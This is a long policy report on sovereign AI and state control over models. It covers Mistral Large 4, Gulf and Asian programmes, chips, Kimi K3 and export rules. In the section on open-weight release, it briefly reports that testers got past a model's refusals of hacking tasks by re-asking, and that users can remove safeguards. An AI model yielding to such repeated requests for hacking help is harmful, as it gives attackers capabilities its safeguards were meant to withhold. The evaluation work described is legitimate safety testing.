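Independent tests placed the Mistral Large 4 preview well behind the leaders. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it was the best model from outside the United States and China, with 38 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but that open models from four Chinese companies scored higher. When the index introduced new tasks later that month, the preview fell to 25 points while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (Le Fil IA, 2026). The new tasks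 alone widened the gap between the two models from 20 points to 33. The preview now scores 22 points below the best Chinese model and 40 below Claude Fable 5.2.

Large 4 improved during the extra training, at least at coding. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28 to 41 percent. That matches Zhipu's GLM-5.3 but is below the 60.9 percent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mistral published blind comparisons of coding answers in which graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64 percent of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 percent.

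Mistral's claims about cybersecurity are less well supported. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called Large 4 the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular". But Large 4 scores 51 percent on one cybersecurity index in the company's own chart, below two Chinese models at 56 and 57 percent.

Mistral has roughly caught up with the best Chinese open-weight models at coding, which would put it six to nine months behind the American leaders. It is further behind on broader tests, though nobody seems to have measured that lag in months.

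### Mistral's chips

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, which took about two months according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). *Mistral AI’s €3B Series D Makes It Europe’s Sovereign AI Champion* (Park, 2026) reports that the company's main data centre, south of Paris, has 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power. xAI planned about 40 times as many chips for its site in Memphis.

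The US government could require a licence for further chip shipments to France, as it did in November for Malaysia and Brazil. This is unlikely, because France is an ally and was in the top tier of the Biden administration's diffusion rule. But the June order against Anthropic's models also applied to allies. If Washington stopped the shipments, the chips already in France would keep working, so Mistral could run Large 4 for years, but it would struggle to train a competitive successor.

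Two of Mistral's largest investors make products that Nvidia depends on. The lithography company ASML became the main shareholder in 2025 with about 11 percent, according to Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). The memory maker Samsung invested about €1 billion in September 2026. These investments give Mistral allies in the supply chain but little protection, because neither company decides who gets Nvidia's chips and both are subject to American export rules.

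Mistral will need more chips. Park reports that it is targeting about 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027 and a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France before 2030, which it is developing with Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi state fund MGX. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) gives a lower figure, up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, perhaps because partners would use part of the campus. Owning its data centers will free Mistral from American cloud companies, but it will have to place another large order with Nvidia or a competitor for every new hall.

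### The French state as customer and investor

On 16 December 2025 the French armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement. According to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, it covers the armed services and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic office. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, runs it. The agreement's value is secret, so the French military's share of Mistral's revenue is unknown.

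Mistral will adapt its models to defence data and install them on the state's own computers, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The ministry could therefore keep using a model for some time even if Mistral objected to how it was being used. According to Army Recognition, the ministry chose a French supplier mainly because American cloud and data laws can apply outside the United States.

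The same ministry still depends on American hardware. *France’s Military AI Ambitions* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes ASGARD, the ministry's classified AI supercomputer. French staff control its operation, but Hewlett-Packard designed it and Nvidia made its chips. RSIS calls this "bounded sovereignty". France can keep its military data and software from the US government, but it cannot yet replace the machines without foreign help.

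Public money also reaches Mistral through its shareholders. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) lists the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund among the lead investors, and Microsoft and Nvidia among the shareholders. *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (Tech.eu, 2026) adds Bpifrance, France's public investment bank; the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg; and Belfius, a bank owned by the Belgian state. Luxembourg's army is also a Mistral customer, under a contract that keeps sensitive data on the army's premises.

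None of these public investors is known to hold more than a small minority stake, so the French state cannot run Mistral as an owner. The state's influence comes from being a shareholder, a prestigious customer and the legislator at once. Mistral will therefore probably listen to a minister's informal request, as OpenAI did when the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### European law and official tests

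Large 4 very likely falls under the EU AI Act's stricter rules for the most powerful models. If the 3,800 chips ran for two months at a third of their rated speed, they performed roughly 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below California's.

French law gives the government stronger powers in a crisis. Since 2023 the cabinet has been able to requisition companies, goods and services by decree when a threat to the nation's essential activities or defence justifies it. The economy ministry can also block a foreign takeover of a company that does sensitive AI work. If Meta tried to buy Mistral, the ministry could stop the sale, as the Chinese government did with Manus, although a French court could review the decision.

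France has no equivalent of China's "core socialist values" rule, but its ordinary criminal law limits what a chatbot may say. Denying the Holocaust is a crime there, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors began investigating Holocaust denial in the output of xAI's Grok.

Officials also tested Large 4 before Mistral released the weights. The company gave "state authorities", security companies and other partners a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities. It did not name the authorities, and nothing suggests that they could have blocked the release. The arrangement resembles the voluntary testing that American developers do with CAISI.

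### Who controls the Gulf developers?

In August 2026 Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration worth "hundreds of millions of Euros" with Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The two plan to develop models for Arabic, speech and cybersecurity, and Mistral will explore using Humain's data centres. Even €200 million would be about a fifth of the roughly €1 billion in annual revenue that Mistral expects to reach by the end of 2026, though the work may be spread over several years. If Mistral came to rely on that income, Saudi officials could influence the company without owning shares in it.

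Humain has almost no independence from the Saudi government. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the company and the fund that owns it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs G42, the largest AI company in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI, a university that the Abu Dhabi government founded, trains models with G42's help. Neither country has an elected legislature or a court that could realistically stop its rulers from directing these developers.

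The US government also has influence over these developers through the chips they use. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, about two and a half times the number in Mistral's main data centre. Both had to accept security and reporting requirements. The US government had already influenced G42's choice of suppliers. The company agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and Microsoft's president then joined G42's board.

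A project called "sovereign" can still depend on American companies at most levels. CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which runs more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in an Oracle cloud, with the American firm Deloitte helping to set it up. One aim is to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate, but under the CLOUD Act, a US warrant might still require Oracle to hand over any data it can retrieve.

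The UAE's models are less impressive than its spending. MBZUAI built K2 Think, released in September 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen. It doesn't need the Chinese government's permission to keep using Qwen's weights, though K2 Think may refuse some of the same political questions as Qwen.

### What Gulf money buys abroad

Gulf funds have also bought shares in the frontier developers. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in xAI and Anthropic. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026, shortly before SpaceX acquired it.

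Most terms of state funds' investments in AI developers are private, but the known ones give the funds few formal rights. In 2024 a company belonging to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, and the shares carried no voting rights. American law encourages non-voting stakes like this because a foreign investor with even a small stake in a sensitive technology company can face a government review if it gets a board seat or access to technical secrets.

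A shareholder without votes can still influence a company that will soon need more money. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured taking purely financial investment from the Gulf, but worried that the prospect of further investment could give those investors soft power. That worry is reasonable, because a company has more to lose by refusing a fund's request when it hopes the fund will invest again.

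MGX's clearest tie to a European developer is its part in the planned data-centre campus with Mistral. A partner in a data centre may have more practical influence than a small shareholder, because it can delay construction or dispute who gets the capacity. The partners have not published their terms, so it is unclear whether MGX could do either.

PitchBook's *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes Gulf funds investing larger sums in data centres at home, which they are building with American companies. The Gulf needs American chips, and American companies want the Gulf's capital and cheap energy. Washington has the stronger position, because other investors can replace much of the Gulf's money, while no other country can supply comparable chips in such numbers.

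### South Korea and India

South Korea's government can shape the models it funds more directly than any American official can shape OpenAI's. The science ministry pays several groups to develop national models, including the SK Telecom group that trained A.X K1. According to CNAS, one of the agencies that gave SK Telecom's group its grants also evaluates the models. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, South Korea's largest search company, from the programme after finding that Naver's model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

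The programme aims to reduce dependence on foreign models, and A.X K1's developers trained it from scratch. But they used Nvidia chips, which SK Telecom bought itself, even though the group includes Rebellions, a Korean company that designs AI chips. South Korea could threaten to withhold memory in return, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that Nvidia's chips need. That threat would be risky, since those companies also depend on American customers and equipment.

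India has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country in the index. CSET finds that they combine Indian models and data with chips from Nvidia and AMD and cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The start-up Sarvam, for example, depended on both the Indian government and an American company for compute. It trained its models with access to 4,096 Nvidia chips that the government subsidised.

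### What sovereign AI programmes buy

Most sovereign AI projects are for computing infrastructure rather than models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of them, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Of the projects that started in the first half of 2026, 80 percent were for infrastructure.

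These are shares of projects, not of money. CNAS also adds up disclosed budgets, and the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the total. But that total combines announced and actual spending, and some entries are hard to interpret. For example, the Abu Dhabi cloud has a listed budget of $3.54 billion, or nearly $900,000 for each of its 4,000 chips, so the budget must cover much more than chips.

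Nvidia supplies about 49 of the infrastructure projects, or 45 percent. The true share could be higher, because the chips for some projects have not been disclosed. Park wrongly applies the 45 percent to all sovereign AI projects.

More than three-fifths of sovereign AI projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, which could mean that countries are becoming more self-reliant or that they are disclosing less.

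Countries that want a model usually adapt one that someone else has published. Of about 63 model projects, only 25 name the model they started from. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of those, and Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second place. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025, but Qwen now appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. Kazakhstan built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

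Another 21 projects train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS says that countries do this because they fear losing access to foreign suppliers, and that all the resulting models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 40 times that number. A small model can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted Switzerland's public model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents.

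### Protection from whom?

Governments give several reasons for these programmes, including jobs, national prestige, military security and better support for local languages. Fear of a cut-off has become a more persuasive reason since June. Stock says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask for "business continuity" above all, because they worry about losing access to closed models. Mistral benefits from that worry, but the 18 days without Fable 5 showed that the worry was justified.

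CNAS argues that a national data centre does not end dependence on American technology and "only shifts exposure from one layer" to another. This is correct, but a cut-off would cause harm much sooner at some layers than at others.

| What a country uses | What Washington could stop | When users would notice | What the home government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American closed model, through a service | Access to the model | Within hours | Regulate its sale and use |
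| An American open-weight model in a national data centre | New versions, new chips and spare parts | After months or years | Also inspect the data centre or shut it down |
| A domestic model in a national data centre | New chips and spare parts | Probably after years, as the hardware ages | Also direct how the developer trains and releases the model |

A country that moves from the top row to the bottom one gains time to negotiate, find other suppliers or wait for a new administration in Washington, even if all its chips come from Nvidia. For a hospital or a power company, an older model that keeps working may be worth more than a better one that could suddenly become unavailable.

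A company can also combine suppliers from rival states. In August Mistral announced that its platform would offer Zhipu's GLM-5.2, although Stock later questioned whether companies could trust Chinese open models. A bank in Milan could therefore use a Chinese model on American chips in a French data centre. No single foreign government could quickly cut off all three, but the bank would still have to satisfy Italian and European regulators.

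The home government also gains power over the model as you move down the rows, as the table's last column shows. A newspaper in Lyon that switches from Claude to Mistral is better off if its editors fear an order from Washington. But if they are investigating the French armed forces ministry, they now depend on a company that has the ministry as a customer and the French public investment bank as a shareholder. They can at least go to an independent court if officials abuse that position. A journalist in Riyadh who switches to a Humain model depends on a company chaired by the crown prince and has no independent court to turn to.

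## Are models with published weights free of state control?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its home state has little control over the copies. No government can recall them, and anyone with enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. The home state can still influence how the developer trains its models and stop it from publishing the next one, and other states can regulate the companies that host the models. Public universities, a charity and networks of volunteers have also published models, but the best-known of these are more than a year behind the frontier.

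### What release changes

If a power company in Nairobi downloads an open-weight Chinese model and installs it on servers with no internet connection, the developer cannot see what the company's engineers ask, alter the model or switch it off. The copy would keep working even if Beijing forbade the developer to serve foreigners, a protection that Anthropic's customers did not have in June.

Release also has drawbacks, which UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the power to ban abusive users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards. They don't always need to, since the testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again. If a government discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can't take the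 model offline with a letter, as happened with Fable 5.

Governments still have power at other points in a model's life.

| Stage | What a government can do | Which government |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Restrict chips, data or staff; set rules on answers | The home state; the United States, through chips |
| Publication | Require a review or licence, or forbid release | The home state |
| Download | Order a website to remove the file | The state where the website's owner is based |
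| Hosting | Regulate or ban companies that sell access | Any state where the host does business |
| Private use | Ban it, though a ban is hard to enforce | The user's own state |
| Next version | Stop its release | The home state |

Once a model's weights are public, a government can restrict its use most easily by targeting the companies that host it. Most people use large open-weight models through such companies, so a ban on hosting would quickly cut off most users in the country. Someone with a private copy and enough chips could still run the model.

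Copies also become outdated. The company in Nairobi can train its copy further on its own documents, but it cannot turn it into next year's model. If a government blocks the next release, existing users keep their copies, but those copies fall further behind as closed models improve. The weights also retain the behavior the developer trained into them, including refusals to discuss Chinese politics.

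Publishing weights can increase the power of states that use the model. Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that a government running published weights has more control than one buying a service, because no supplier can withdraw the model. If the Pentagon had relied on an open-weight model instead of Claude, for example, it would not have needed anyone to agree to its terms of use. But a government without its own supply of chips would still depend on another state for hardware.

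### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was then the largest open-weight model available. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the file size as 1.56 terabytes. Downloading it over an ordinary 100-megabit connection would take about a day and a half.

Running it is harder. Twelve of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can only just hold the file, leaving little room for users' questions and documents. Since H200s usually come in servers of eight, a buyer would probably need two servers. One server with eight of the newer B300s has enough memory and probably costs several hundred thousand dollars. Serving thousands of people at once takes many such servers. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions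 of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity.

Kimi K3's design makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests, but does not reduce the memory it needs. The model consists partly of small networks called experts, and SemiAnalysis reports that it activates only 16 of 896 at a time. A computer therefore does a small fraction of the calculations that all 2.8 trillion weights would require, but it still has to store every expert because the next word may require different ones. A user could keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory and run the model without AI chips, but it would answer very slowly.

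Moonshot's licence also gives the company some control over large hosts. If a business sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. This would cover Amazon or Microsoft, but not a small host or the power company in Nairobi. The licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 model required large companies only to display the model's name. Willison notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source", a term that normally implies fewer restrictions.

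The agreement lets both governments interfere. Beijing could tell Moonshot not to sign with American hosts, and Washington could forbid those hosts to sign with Moonshot. A host that ignored the licence might win in court, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a computer calculated during training. But a large company would probably rather drop the model than become the test case. For now, access is easy. On the day of the release, Willison found seven companies offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

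Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models in joint hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI, but it beat Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks. UK AISI had earlier estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The smaller gap does not show that open-weight developers will catch up, because none had yet matched the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

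Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable and more politically exposed hedge against a cut-off than people commonly assume. For example, a customer in Nairobi can download Kimi K3, which is within months of the frontier and which nobody can switch off, but whether a successor's weights are published depends on the Chinese government.

### Beijing's changing policy on open releases

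The Chinese government has generally welcomed open releases. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes open release as a national strategy. Two days after Kimi K3 launched, the Beijing municipal government promoted the model to foreign readers in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

Open release suits China because it is short of chips. Foreign companies that download a Chinese model run it on their own hardware, so the developer can use more of its chips for training. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open release gives Chinese chipmakers models to optimise for.

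Beijing could still stop Chinese developers from publishing model weights, by law or by informal pressure. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because anyone using a private model to reach many people in China would still have to go through monitored platforms. Officials would be more likely to clamp down over a model that could seriously damage Chinese computer networks.

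The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also discussed limits on advanced open models in its summer talks with developers. The limits might have applied only to future models. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, one idea was to restrict foreign downloads of weights while still letting foreigners use the models as a service. Developers would have kept their foreign revenue, but foreign users would have lost the independence that downloading gives them.

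In May, Chinese legal experts suggested a tiered system in which developers of basic open models would make a simple filing, more advanced models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Cheung and Wang thought in August that Beijing was moving towards this approach. However, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, says the leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models. That may have been true of their own companies, but they also had foreign customers to reassure.

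The draft export list of 16 October, which would automatically permit the publication of weights, was milder than the summer's proposals. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Kimi K3, which is already public, would therefore not be withdrawn under the draft.

China's commerce ministry says that installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, so a developer might need a full licence to install one privately for a bank in Jakarta. But it would get permission automatically if it published the same weights worldwide. A developer could therefore avoid the control on private transfers by publishing the model, as with the exemption in the Biden administration's diffusion rule.

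This openness has limits. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China's draft controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The controls are presumably meant for specialised tools, but a strong general model can also write malicious code and find flaws. If officials applied the ban to general models, it could stop the release of the open models closest to the frontier.

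### Washington's options

The US government has no general ban on publishing or downloading weights. Its export regulations exclude most published software and technology, and its 2025 AI plan encouraged developers to publish models. The clearest restrictions apply to the government's own computers. In December 2025, for example, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, but private companies could keep using them.

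In July 2026, American officials threatened investigations and sanctions against Chinese AI companies after accusing Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published the model's weights, China's commerce ministry argued in reply that distillation was widespread in both countries (MOFCOM, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

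Full sanctions on Moonshot would affect companies that host its models more than private users. An American cloud company could not pay Moonshot or sign the agreement that the K3 licence requires. An engineer who had already downloaded the weights would not need to deal with Moonshot, and could argue that they are "informational materials", which the emergency powers act exempts. Washington could also order Hugging Face, the American company that distributes the weights, to take them down, but people could still get them from Chinese websites or copy them from one another.

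Restrictions on American closed models can make Chinese open ones more attractive. When the Commerce Department issued its June order against Anthropic, Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Fortune that it was "a great move for China". An American ban on hosting Chinese models would limit that effect inside the United States but would not bind hosts in Singapore or Brazil.

### Lessons from encryption

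The United States has tried to control copyable software before. In the early 1990s, it treated strong encryption programs as munitions, so exporting one required a licence. American companies could generally export only weakened versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found a key in eight days by trying them on borrowed computers.

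In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. US export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code on paper, posted it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer.

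The controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. Copying PGP cost almost nothing, any home computer could run it, and programmers elsewhere could write similar software from published mathematics. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that they were losing sales.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also challenged the controls in court, arguing that the licence requirement violated his freedom of speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in San Francisco agreed. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but in January 2000 the government largely freed published source code from the controls. Three months later, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

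It is unclear whether these rulings would protect model weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read trillions of numbers and learn what the developer meant. A judge might still protect the publication of weights as part of scientific communication. If courts do not protect it, Congress would be freer to require a licence before an American developer publishes a powerful model.

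The encryption controls affected companies more than individuals. For years, Netscape gave most foreign users a version of its web browser with weak 40-bit encryption, because a company with offices and shareholders could not ignore the law as easily as an anonymous person uploading PGP. Similarly, a ban on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 would probably persuade large hosts to remove it, but would do little to stop a skilled group that already had the file.

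The comparison with PGP fails on hardware, because PGP ran on a home computer, while Kimi K3 needs a dozen H200s to run at a useful speed. A state that controls the supply of chips can therefore limit how many people use a model even after everyone can download it. It can also limit who makes the next one. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely on his own, but nobody can train a frontier model that way.

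That limit weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer weights, as Zhipu says it did with GLM-5.4. A shortage of chips can delay the spread of a given ability, perhaps by years, but probably can't prevent it. The shortage also restricts misuse less than ordinary business, because a criminal group may need only one server, while a hospital system that serves thousands of staff needs many.

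### Models from universities, charities and volunteers

Kimi K3 comes from a company that has to keep the Chinese government satisfied. Some open-weight models come from public bodies, charities or people who pool their computers, and the table lists the best-known recent examples. The last column dates each model by the release of an older model it roughly matched, or by its own release, so the figures are rough minimums for December 2026.

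| Model | Legal home | Main funders | Chips | Weights | Distance behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (September 2025) | Switzerland | Swiss federal government | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s | 70 billion | More than two years |
| OLMo 3 (November 2025) | United States | Paul Allen's estate, a US government agency and Nvidia | Up to 1,024 Nvidia H100s | 32 billion | At least a year and a half |
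| INTELLECT-1 (November 2024) | United States | Venture investors; contributors of compute | Up to 112 Nvidia H100s on three continents | 10 billion | More than three years |
| Hermes 4.3 (December 2025) | United States | Venture investors, chiefly from cryptocurrency | Nvidia chips at several sites | 36 billion | At least a year |

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, made Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. Outsiders can therefore check the code and data used to train Apertus, which they cannot do with Kimi K3. They could in principle also train it again without the Swiss government, but would need roughly six million chip-hours, or two months on 4,096 chips.

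The Swiss government funds the universities and the computer behind Apertus, so it could end the project by cutting their budgets. A minister would find it harder to slip a political slant into the model, because anyone can inspect its training data. Apertus also depends on the United States for chips, and the abandoned US diffusion rule would have capped chip exports to Switzerland.

OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle charity founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Ai2 publishes OLMo's data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished weights. It does not need to earn a profit, but it is still not free of the state. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised it $75 million for open models, and Nvidia promised another $77 million. As an American organisation, Ai2 would also have to obey any American rule on publishing weights.

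These models lag so far behind mainly because they were trained with less compute. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half of the estimate for Mistral Large 4 and about a sixteenth of California's threshold for frontier models. OLMo 3 used about a sixth as much compute as Apertus.

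INTELLECT-1 tested whether people could train a model without a central data centre. Normally, the chips sit in one building and exchange their updates to the weights after every training step. A model with 10 billion weights produces about 40 gigabytes of updates per step, which would take nearly an hour to send over a 100-megabit internet connection. Training involves many thousands of steps, so it would take years at that speed.

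Prime Intellect, a company in San Francisco, solved much of this problem by exchanging updates less often:

1. Each site received a full copy of the model and a different part of the training text.
2. It trained its copy for 100 steps without contacting the others.
3. It compressed the total change to a quarter of its usual size and sent it out.
4. The sites averaged their changes, updated their copies and began again.

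This cut communication by a factor of about 400. Thirty contributors provided computers, sites could join or leave during the run, and training finished in 42 days. But INTELLECT-1 used only about 6 × 10^22 operations, a hundredth of what Apertus needed. Each site also needed a server with eight H100s, so most contributors were not hobbyists.

Nous Research, a New York company, uses a similar approach. Its Psyche network coordinates contributors through a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. That makes the network harder to shut down than one company's server, although American authorities could still order Nous to stop developing it. Nous trained Hermes 4.3 over Psyche, but started from a model that ByteDance had trained conventionally and published.

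Prime Intellect has also built on Chinese weights. For INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, it took a 106-billion-parameter model from Zhipu and trained it further on 512 H200s in a single cluster. The result was far more capable than INTELLECT-1, but Zhipu, a Chinese company, had carried out the most expensive stage of training.

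## What would it take to build a frontier model that no single state could stop?

A frontier model that no single state could stop would need complete sites in at least two countries, backers and customers in several more, and chips that neither the United States nor China could withhold. Money could buy nearly all of these except the chips. A site like xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis costs about $36 billion and can be built in less than 16 months, but developing a supply of advanced chips that doesn't rely on American technology would probably take well over a decade. In the near term, a group of countries could at most build a model that no single government could quickly switch off, though the United States could still delay its successors.

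### The layers a developer depends on

*Sovereign AI: Rethinking Autonomy in the Age of Global Interdependence* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) measures a country's AI sovereignty as a weighted sum of its control over data, compute, models and norms. In a sum, strong control over data can make up for weak control over compute. This measure may suit a government dividing up a budget, but a state that can cut off a single essential layer can stop the whole project. Whether a frontier model could withstand this depends on its developer's weakest layer and how long the developer could last without it.

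| Layer | Who can cut it off | What a substitute would need | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States above all; also Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China | A supply chain without American technology or Chinese minerals | Well over ten years |
| Data centres | The country where they stand | A second complete site in another country | One to three years |
| Energy | The same country | A private power plant, with its own fuel and turbines | One to five years |
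| Money | The home states of lenders and investors | Backers in several countries | Months to two years |
| Staff | States that refuse visas or restrict travel | Researchers from several countries, and chips for them to learn on | Several years |
| Data | Courts and regulators where the developer works | Stored copies in several countries | Months |
| Legal home | The country of incorporation | A company elsewhere, or an organisation under a treaty | Months for a company, years for a treaty |
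| Customers | Any state that bans the product | Sales in several regions | Several years |

The times are rough estimates and assume that the developer has the money.

Chips are the weakest layer because several governments can each interrupt the supply. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), two South Korean companies make about 85 percent of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and an American company makes the rest. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. It also controls about 79 percent of the production of germanium, which is used in the fibre-optic cables that connect machines in a data centre. A rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop.

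China's experience suggests that replacing foreign chipmaking machines is slow. Its latest state chip fund has $47.5 billion, yet foreign companies still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market for those machines.

A developer could buy Huawei's chips instead, at a high price. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at $6.4 billion and 170 megawatts, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about two and a half times the cost and electricity of Colossus 2 per unit of computing power. Matching Colossus 2 at those rates would take about $88 billion and 1.5 million Huawei chips. Goujon and colleagues' most pessimistic estimate is that Huawei will be able to make about 1.2 million in 2027. The buyer would also come to depend on the Chinese government, and the American government might retaliate. Huawei's reported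 attempts to sell small numbers of chips in the Gulf and South-East Asia have already failed under that threat.

Buying chips early is a cheaper protection. If its supply were cut off, a developer with a large stock could train a few more models while it negotiated, although its rivals would be moving on to better chips.

A state can always close a data centre on its own soil, so the developer would need a second site abroad with its own copy of the weights, data and software. Each site must be able to carry on alone, but the two don't have to train one model together, which is slow over long distances. A second site roughly doubles the cost, or halves the size of each site if the budget is fixed.

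The availability of power often determines where such a site can go. To start Colossus 2 quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that North America accounted for 80 percent of the power in giant data centres proposed in 2025, and that the largest projects plan their own off-grid supply. The grid operator cannot cut off power to a site that runs on its own plant, but the government that licenses the plant still can.

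A developer without chips struggles to hire experienced staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly blames China's shortage of AI talent on its shortage of compute. Goujon and colleagues explain that a developer with few chips runs few experiments, so its researchers learn less, and the best ones prefer better-equipped laboratories. A new project would face the same problem until its chips arrived.

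Data is easier to protect, because a developer can keep copies in several countries. Regulators can still object to how the developer collected the data. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks, partly over the use of personal data in training.

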